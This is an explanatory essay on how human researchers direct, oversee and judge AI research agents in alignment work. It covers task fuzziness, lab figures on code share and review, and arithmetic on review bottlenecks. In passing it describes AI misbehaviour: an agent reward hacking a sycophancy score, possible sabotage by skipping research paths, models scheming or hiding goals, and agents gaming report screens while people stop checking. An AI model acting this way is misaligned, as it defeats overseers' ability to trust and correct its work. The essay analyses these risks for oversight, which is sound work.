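# Human Researchers as Supervisors of AI Research Agents

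## What does it mean for a person to supervise AI research agents?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers in the field train models to be honest, design tests that might catch a model deceiving its users, study how models work internally, and try to estimate whether a new model is safe to release. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps, such as proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments, over many hours with little human input. Supervising research agents means deciding what they should work on, following what they do, and deciding which of their results to believe.

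This kind of supervision is new as a daily job. Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that at the start of 2025, alignment researchers at the AI company Anthropic still wrote most of their code by hand. Within about a year, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of it and had taken over most of the work of reading transcripts, the long records of how a model under study behaved.

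A day of supervision might begin with a researcher who wants to reduce a chatbot's sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. In the morning she writes a one-page brief, picks three public tests of sycophancy as the score to improve, and starts five agents, each with its own copy of a small model. By mid-afternoon all five have reported back. The first trained its copy on several thousand invented conversations and raised the score a little. The second raised it a great deal, but in the sample conversations its model contradicts everyone, including users who are right. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, so she stops the agent. The third spent its time on a technical setting that hardly matters, so she has it test whether the model gives way when a user objects several times in a row. The last two tried the same idea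 and report opposite results. She reads both sets of code, finds that one agent tested its model on conversations that were also in the training data, and provisionally believes the other. Before going home she orders a rerun and writes a note on how much the finding should count when her team decides whether the next chatbot is ready.

### The steps of a research project

Her project has seven steps, and her own work on it consists of direction, oversight and judgement. Direction means deciding what the agents work on and what counts as success. Oversight means following the work closely enough to catch a bad method, a shortcut or a bug. Judgement means deciding what a result shows and how much to rely on it.

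| Step | In the sycophancy project | Part of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Sycophancy, ahead of the chatbot's other faults | Direction |
| Define success | Higher scores on three public tests | Direction |
| Propose a method | Reviewing each agent's training plan | Oversight |
| Run it | Spotting the model that contradicts everyone | Oversight |
| Interpret the result | Asking what a higher score means for real conversations | Judgement |
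| Decide whether to trust it | Choosing between two contradictory reports | Judgement |
| Combine it with other results | Weighing the finding in the decision to release the next chatbot | Judgement |

The agents propose and run the methods, so in those two rows the person mostly checks their work. In practice, the rows overlap. When the researcher sent her third agent to study repeated objections, she changed the problem halfway through the afternoon, which she could do only because she had read its report.

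How closely a supervisor must follow the agents' work depends on the project. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda from June 2026, separates projects with a known destination from open-ended exploration. When the destination is known, the supervisor can mainly check whether the output meets the requirements. Exploration branches, often with no clear stopping point, so the supervisor needs to know which paths the agents took and why, which failed, and which they never tried. An agent may skip a promising path through incompetence, to save its budget, or, in the worst case, as sabotage. An uncaught early error can also invalidate every branch that builds on it. The agenda identifies human attention and decision-making as the scarce resource in such work, and its author already finds it hard to manage a handful of agents.

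The 2025 essay *Building AI Research Fleets* predicted that automation would make every researcher a middle manager, and that agents would send people updates and ask for guidance instead of waiting for prompts. The comparison to a middle manager fits the sycophancy researcher, who wrote no code all day.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some of her decisions took seconds, while others could occupy a team for a month. Much of the difference comes from how clearly people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction credited to Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research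 paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

An alignment task is outcome-gradable if a program can score the result against a measure that people fixed in advance. One example is lowering a model's sycophancy on a set of public tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents this task and nine similar ones, such as reducing deception. On each test, they measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the agent's method closed, with 0 meaning no improvement and 1 meaning a perfect score.

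As an example of a fuzzy alignment task, suppose a team trains a small model to hide a goal from its users, then finds a technique that exposes the goal. Two careful researchers could disagree widely about how much this experiment should reassure anyone about a much larger model whose goals nobody planted.

A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people struggle to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet they recognise a bus without difficulty. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement of the answer is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps little if they all share the flaw. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed, despite the lack of evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether. It took the experiments of Michelson and Morley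 in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to dislodge the belief.

Alignment has an unusually large share of fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot directly measure what they most want to know. A team can make a model more capable by repeatedly training it and testing it on a benchmark, but nobody can safely find out whether a powerful model will do serious harm by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and infer from them how a powerful model would behave. The largest of these inferences is the overall safety assessment, in the last row of the table, which draws on many pieces of research to judge how likely a new AI model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues express this assessment as a probability that the model is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They fear that errors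 in such assessments will go undetected.

Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research sits at the crisp end. Leike is fairly hopeful. He lists several areas that already have a usable score, including automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in a second and a third grades the transcript. He suggests that in other areas people could write a detailed marking scheme and refine it until agents found it hard to cheat. His list includes scalable oversight, the search for methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided, but Chen and colleagues name it as an example of a hard-to-supervise task.

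Both descriptions can be right. The score Leike has in mind comes from experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, and it measures how much of the performance gap between them the strong model recovers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the task of raising this score to its first automated alignment researchers, its name for research agents that work on an alignment problem. In that experiment, the weak model stands in for people and the strong model for a future system much smarter than they are. Raising the score is a crisp task, but a higher score does not answer the fuzzy question of whether a weak model resembles a human supervisor closely enough for the result to carry over.

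Crisp tasks also contain fuzzy decisions. One reader of Leike's essay objected that an agent writing the code for an experiment chooses what to plot and which odd patterns to mention, and a supervisor cannot practically double-check every such choice. Leike had conceded that research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions, might become a bottleneck. But he wrote that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their research time on decisions of taste, so automating the engineering would still help enormously. Time is probably the wrong measure of these decisions' importance, though, since a choice that takes a minute can determine whether a month of experiments was worth running.

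### The proposal to automate alignment research

In 2022, before AI agents could do alignment research, Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that people build an AI system just aligned enough to speed up that research. They could then use it to look for the rest of the solution instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. The proposal relied on the belief that people find it easier to recognise a promising idea than to come up with one.

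OpenAI built a team around the same idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" that the company could then run in large numbers. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were to lead the work, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. They had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Later that month, in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected automation to proceed task by task, with people moving to whatever the AI systems could not yet do. He thought the large gains would come only once AI did 99 per cent or more of the tasks.

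In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined the goal more exactly as an "alignment MVP", an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that building one can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the alignment MVP, and with its help they would probably reach superintelligence sooner. Building the MVP first might also succeed where people working alone would fail. Carlsmith acknowledges that this approach could still fail if no amount of expert-level research is enough, or if capable AI arrives too late to do enough of it.

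Advocates want to automate alignment research because human researchers are few and slow. Carlsmith worries that, without a deliberate slowdown, these researchers would run out of time, because AI systems would be rapidly improving AI systems while safety work still depended on scarce people. Yet the same people have to tell the agents what to do and decide which results to believe. Their supervision capacity is the amount of AI research they can direct and check to a given standard in a given time. If agents produce more than that, the surplus has to wait, or people have to accept it on trust.

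How quickly people reach that limit depends on what the agents are doing. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. In the first, a reviewer only has to check whether a number went up. In the second, ordinary science, the reviewer checks whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. In the third, conceptual research, people can do little except think about the argument. He puts much of alignment research in the second category, so he is optimistic about it. Conceptual research worries him more because people have a poor record of reaching agreement on such questions, as in philosophy or political debate. His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

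### How the supervisor's job would change

In the earlier of two stages of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents improve models' scores on alignment measures, build test environments and watch other models' outputs for misbehaviour. People set the targets and broad directions, and they assemble the overall safety assessment, sometimes by a method as informal as surveying research staff. People therefore make most of the fuzzy decisions that matter, such as whether a finding will hold outside the experiment, whether a higher score reflects better behaviour or just a better way of passing the test, and when there is enough evidence. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods on a scale that people cannot match, and people refine what the agents find.

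In the later stage, agents would invent new lines of research and ways to measure progress in them. They would also increasingly write the safety assessments, using concepts that might become unfamiliar to human readers. People would evaluate the finished work, give general direction and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare people in this role to a funding body that evaluates the results of a research grant.

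The comparison implies that direction would shrink to broad steering and oversight of single experiments would mostly disappear. Supervisors would then have to rely far more on judgement, and they would be judging work they had not followed. The sycophancy researcher settled a contradiction by reading two sets of code. A supervisor in a funder's position, with hundreds of reports to read, would probably have to ask another agent to do that.

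People would still have a part in the research at that stage. An alignment MVP does not require what Carlsmith calls a "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in making sure that the research is sound and safe. Agents could in principle work without pause while people read the output as it appeared and stepped in only when they found a problem. This need not slow the agents down, but its safety depends on people finding the problems in time.

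## What do human researchers still do inside AI companies, and is review already a constraint?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how their staff share work with agents, but their figures cover all AI research and development, of which safety is a small part. At Anthropic, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for research and development in one sample week of July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how much engineering people have handed to agents, but a weaker guide to how alignment researchers spend their time.

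### Code and output

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

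Anthropic thinks the 80 per cent figure is too low, because its method for tracing code to Claude has gaps. Some of the remaining lines also came from other software rather than from people. The company calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Both figures have since risen. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude accounted for over 90 per cent of code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

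The June report also includes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and the independent evaluator METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

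METR had already criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The March poll may have had a larger sample, but calibration remains a problem because the poll asked people to imagine doing their current job without tools they used all day.

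Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold estimate. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, but Redwood's author guesses that making people's labour five times as fast would be enough. If so, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling, so the author wants credible internal measurements of the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer researchers' speed from the eightfold rise in code, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

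### Who leads the research

An AI can write most of the code while following someone else's plan. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much of the research and development Claude leads. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

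Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI R&D work at the "leads" level in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above. None was fully autonomous, which Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. At level 5, the fully autonomous level, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

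Anthropic's own models did the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages. The estimate could overstate Claude's contribution, because those records cover an agent's work at length but may miss a researcher deciding a project's direction in a conversation. The rise since February is more informative than the exact share, if the records and the rating method stayed much the same.

METR's interviews at Anthropic also suggest that people remain closely involved. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Staff said this help came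 mainly from AI assisting people, with a smaller contribution from fully autonomous work, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Agents did more over the year but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

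OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

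Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and OpenAI warned that this could explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Even in October, agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Those failures can take a lot of work to find. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can require substantial correction.

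OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. People often remember a shared idea as their own, so these accounts may understate what the agents contributed. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in generating ideas for long.

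Anthropic also sees research taste as a human advantage for now. But when it tested a model on moments where researchers had taken a detour, the model often chose a better next step than they had.

### How often people decide and intervene

A rating such as "leads" summarises a whole task without showing the decisions made within it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined such decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The roughly 235,000 users came from many occupations, so the study describes coding with agents in general rather than research at Anthropic.

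A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a user's prompt and the work Claude did in response. A prompt led to an average of around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, so four turns could leave a user with nearly 10,000 words to read. The amount depended on the user's expertise, which a model also rated. Novices typically received about 600 words per prompt, while experts, who are best able to check Claude's work, received about 3,200.

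The study left out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges prompts with the agent as it works. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the decisions there, so the 70 per cent figure is likely too high for agents that run unattended for hours.

An earlier Anthropic study measured how often users step in. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before running a command or changing a file, but users can approve all such actions automatically. The Decoder reported that new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

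Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble instead, which would explain both trends. They still interrupted fewer than one turn in ten. Often there was little to interrupt, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The June report describes a year-long decline in how often Anthropic employees correct Claude, redirect it or take over in the middle of a task. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Better work would produce this trend, but so would less attentive supervision, because users do not correct errors they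 overlook. A judge that reads only the transcript may overlook the same errors.

### Three claims about review

In the June report, Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Later in the report, it says that human code review already "has become a new bottleneck" inside the company. It gives no figures for either statement.

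A bottleneck in review could mean that review takes up more of people's time, that it delays their work, or that they have started to skip it. These problems do not always occur together. If a company's engineers stopped reading most of their code, there would be no review queue, and they might spend less time on review than before.

There is only indirect evidence that review takes a growing share of time. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code instead of typing it, but the June report does not break down their hours. At OpenAI, the amount of work available for review has grown. Infobae reports that in October the company's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and that at peak times two thirds of them had four or more agents running at once. If an agent workday lasts eight hours, each researcher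 had about 46 hours of agent activity to follow every day, more than anyone can follow closely. Researchers may have spent more time reviewing, or they may have read only the results.

The claim that review delays work rests mainly on Anthropic's statement that review is already a bottleneck. The company is well placed to notice this, but without waiting times, outsiders cannot tell whether a typical change waits an hour or a week. Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so some of the delay may come from choosing between projects. At OpenAI, some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", low-quality work that people must review closely before scaling it up. These complaints indicate that review comes before large experiments, but not how long it delays them.

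Any delay at Anthropic did not prevent the acceleration that METR found. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, computing power or data would be significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months. It did not list human review, and it acknowledged that it might be missing important bottlenecks. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the public version, removing most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of various bottlenecks. The findings also concern model capabilities on well-specified tasks, where a score can replace much of the human checking, so they are weak evidence about research that people have to judge for themselves.

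The claim that people are reviewing less has the most data behind it, at least for individual actions. Experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically about twice as often as beginners. Users who keep the permission requests may not read them carefully either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

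People also review very few of the transcripts flagged by Anthropic's internal monitoring. Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The monitors look for threats and worrying behaviour, so these figures do not show how carefully people check whether an experiment is sound.

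The growth in code suggests that people review finished work less closely too. If Anthropic counted code the same way in June and October, the amount per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. People probably did not read the additional code as carefully as they read code in 2024, although an automated reviewer now checks each change before it is merged. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

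Supervisors can sometimes read less of an AI's work without supervising it less well. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's systems, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The errors became a thousand times rarer, so the engineer didn't have to study each fix to have good evidence that they worked. A supervisor who skims a report on whether a model is hiding its goals has no similar error count to check.

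## How much can limited supervision reduce the gain from automated research?

No AI company has published a measurement of how much of the benefit of research agents it loses because people cannot direct and check enough of the agents' work. The examples below use arithmetic to show how large the loss might be and what it depends on. All their numbers are illustrative, including the 100-hour project and the team of 20 reviewers.

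### The time a project takes

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours. Execution, such as writing code and running experiments, takes 80 of them, and direction and checking take the other 20. If agents do the execution 50 times as fast, it takes 1.6 hours. Direction and checking still take 20 hours, so the whole project takes 21.6 hours, about 4.6 times as fast as before.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times as fast. In the example, f is 0.8 and k is 50. The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 5, however fast the agents get, so making them another twenty times faster would hardly help. Anthropic uses the same law to explain its bottleneck in code review.

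The gain depends much more on the human hours than on the agents' speed. Those hours may well grow, because people have to check code they did not write and agents may run many more experiments per project than a person would. If direction and checking take 40 hours instead of 20, the gain falls to about 2.4.

| Hours of direction and checking | Gain if agents are 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
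|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

A researcher can run several projects at once while her agents work. But each project still takes 20 hours of her time, down from 100, so she can finish at most five times as many as before.

### The number of results people can read

Amdahl's law applies if people check everything before a project counts as finished, but agents could instead keep producing results while people check what they can. Twenty researchers who each review for 20 hours a week have 400 hours, enough to check 50 results at eight hours each. If agents produce 500 results that week, 90% go unchecked, and if they produce 1,000, 95% do.

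In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates a far larger gap. He imagines 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand full-time researchers could read about 100 million words a day, one ten-thousandth of that. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's computing power, by 2030 they would write close to a million times as much as the researchers could read.

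This overstates the problem in one respect, because nobody needs to read every token an agent writes. Lermen himself concludes that supervisors will need heavily compressed summaries. But summaries might not close the gap. If agents condensed every ten million tokens of work into a 5,000-word report, his 10,000 agents would still write about 100,000 reports a day, five times as many as the thousand researchers could read, let alone check.

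Automation also frees some time for review. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on the economics of automation, describes workers who split a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks and can spend any hours they save on the remaining ones. If the 20 researchers stopped writing code and reviewed for 35 hours a week, they would clear 87 results instead of 50. They could make this switch only once, but the agents' output could keep growing.

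### The quality of what people accept

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 20 per cent of the agents' results are sound, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of sound results and 20 per cent of flawed ones. Of the 50 results they read, 10 are sound and 40 are flawed. They accept nine sound results and eight flawed ones, so about 53 per cent of what they accept is sound. If they rush and accept half of the flawed results, they accept 20 flawed results along with the same nine sound ones, and the sound share falls to about 31 per cent.

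If a share p of results is sound, and reviewers accept a share a of sound results and a share b of flawed ones, the sound share of accepted results is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b). When most results are flawed, b has a large effect on this share because it applies to the larger group.

A team under pressure might tolerate a higher b in exchange for speed. If reviewers spent four hours on each result instead of eight, they would read 100 a week. At the hasty error rate, they would accept 18 sound results, twice as many as before, and 40 flawed ones, five times as many as before.

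That could be a good trade if errors soon become obvious, as when a training method fails the first time somebody uses it, but it is a terrible one if people combine the findings into a single judgement. The EIG essay draws on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one weak link reduces the value of a whole effort. For example, a safety assessment might depend on five accepted results and fail if any of them is flawed. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are sound is about 4 per cent with the careful reviewers and 0.3 per cent with the hasty ones.

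Reviewers can become less careful even without a queue. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation, where people watching a competent system tend to stop double-checking after the first few outputs turn out fine.

### Substitution between human and AI work

The 4.6-fold gain assumes that every project needs fixed amounts of execution and direction, but researchers can often substitute one for the other. For example, a researcher can have agents try ten training methods instead of spending a day deciding which is the most promising.

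Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At high values, either input can easily replace the other. Amdahl's law is the case of zero elasticity. At an elasticity of one, the same project with the same agents would gain a factor of about 23 instead of 4.6, so the estimated gain depends heavily on which value is closer to the truth.

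Substitution also makes productivity harder to measure. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a code change takes, and she switches to four documents and eight code changes. Her old list of tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 per cent. Her new list would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. If she divides her time well, the gain in the value of her work lies between the two.

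The range widens as AI gets faster. In a second example, AI speeds up code changes fivefold, and the two measures give 67 and 200 per cent. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. Someone who does many of these tasks can report an enormous speedup while producing little extra value.

### An estimate from Anthropic's code

In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used the idea of substitution to estimate Anthropic's "researcher uplift" from its eightfold rise in code per person. An uplift of 2 means that agents help as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that agents help only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

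In the simplest model, which has an elasticity of one, the uplift is the growth in code raised to the power of the share of time that coding used to take. With eightfold growth in code and a share of 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Kwa then tried other elasticities and got nearly the same answer.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
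|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No speedup is enough | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The answer depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so only a huge speedup could have produced eight times the code, and that speedup frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all day coding, so a modest speedup is enough.

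The first row bears on the bottleneck claim. If agents could neither help with nor replace half of research work, researchers could at most double their output and would have no use for more than twice the code, but Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would require an implausible coding speedup and leave researchers spending almost no time on code.

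That conclusion depends on the assumption that researchers use their time well. Someone who believes that direction and checking are a hard limit could conclude from the same eightfold rise that most of the extra code was of little use. Kwa acknowledges this possibility and mentions colleagues at METR who had agents build a diagram of every dependency in a project, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. People may also write more code simply because it has become more fun.

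AI-written code may also be wordier. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true figure at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold. Kwa also built a model in which agents speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. It gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 with the full eightfold rise, and about 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for wordiness. His central estimate is 2.5.

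Nate Rush, also at METR, finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, engineers are producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. In Kwa's simplest model, that would mean an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also unsure which employees the average covers.

Kwa's estimate was stable across elasticities partly by luck. The offsetting effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to the earlier figure of eight. With the later figure of 45, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at an elasticity of one and 12 at an elasticity of two. Estimating the uplift would then require measuring the elasticity as well as the growth in code output.

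The effect of limited supervision has proved difficult to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour as a possible bottleneck if agents can help with only some parts of research, for example because they lack taste. It reports that an earlier attempt to estimate how well labour and computing power for experiments substitute for each other was inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Neither method would isolate the effect of supervision, but a company could ask managers the same question about hours of review.

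Researcher uplift speeds up a company's progress by a smaller factor than the uplift itself, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt under which an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast.

Anthropic's own figures have a similar gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* says that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the roughly twofold acceleration METR found. A bottleneck in human judgement would produce such a gap, but so would a shortage of computing power or exaggerated answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in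 informal Slack polls.

### Ways around the bottleneck

People who doubt that supervision will hold research back have several replies, and each changes a different part of the arithmetic.

People can choose to read only the most promising results. A team with 500 results and time to study 50 would skim all 500, or have an AI system rank them, and study the best. This makes p, the share of sound results among those that people read, higher than if the team picked at random.

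*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much such screening can help. If people screen K items and check B of them, the share of checked items that are worthwhile can rise from p to at most p + 0.59 × √(JK/B), where J is the information, in bits, that the quick screen gives about whether an item is worth checking. In the running example, p is 0.2, K/B is 10, and a perfect screen would give about 0.72 bits. A screen that gave only 0.01 bits could still raise the share from 20 to as much as 39 per cent. If the share reached 39 per cent and reviewers were careful, the proportion of accepted results that are sound would rise from 53 to about 74 per cent.

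So even weak screening can be valuable, but You shows that screening more items before checking a few brings large gains only if a small number are far better than the rest. Otherwise the benefit grows very slowly as more items are screened. His analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. Agents that learn what a good report looks like might get flawed work ranked highly, which would lower p among the results people read. Selection also suits some safety questions poorly. If 500 agents look for signs that a model is hiding a goal, a team that reads only the 50 most polished reports may miss the one that found something.

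Another reply is that checking research may take far less time than doing it, which was part of the original case for automating alignment research. If so, both the eight hours per result and the human hours in Amdahl's law would fall. At one hour per result, the 20 reviewers could check 400 of the 500 results. In the 100-hour project, suppose 12 of the 20 human hours go to checking and eight to direction. Cutting the checking time by 90% would double the gain, from 4.6 to about 9.3, and leave the eight hours of direction as the main limit.

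The saving is real only if quick checks catch as many errors as slow ones. Using AI systems is the obvious way to speed up checking, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. If a result needed approval from two independent reviewers, each as accurate as the careful ones above, about 84 per cent of accepted results would be sound. If the second reviewer made the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 53 per cent.

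Researchers can also substitute experiments for careful choice. When an experiment takes few resources, they have less reason to spend hours deciding whether to run it, so hours of direction become hours of execution and f rises. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His agent tried about 700 changes to the code that trains a small language model and, over two days, found around 20 that helped. Together they improved the training time by about 11 per cent.

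Fewer than 3 per cent of the 700 changes were useful, but this low rate was not a problem because a program scored every change. People would have needed 5,600 hours to review them all, at eight hours each. Without an automatic score, making experiments easier to run gives people more to review, for example 500 results instead of 50.

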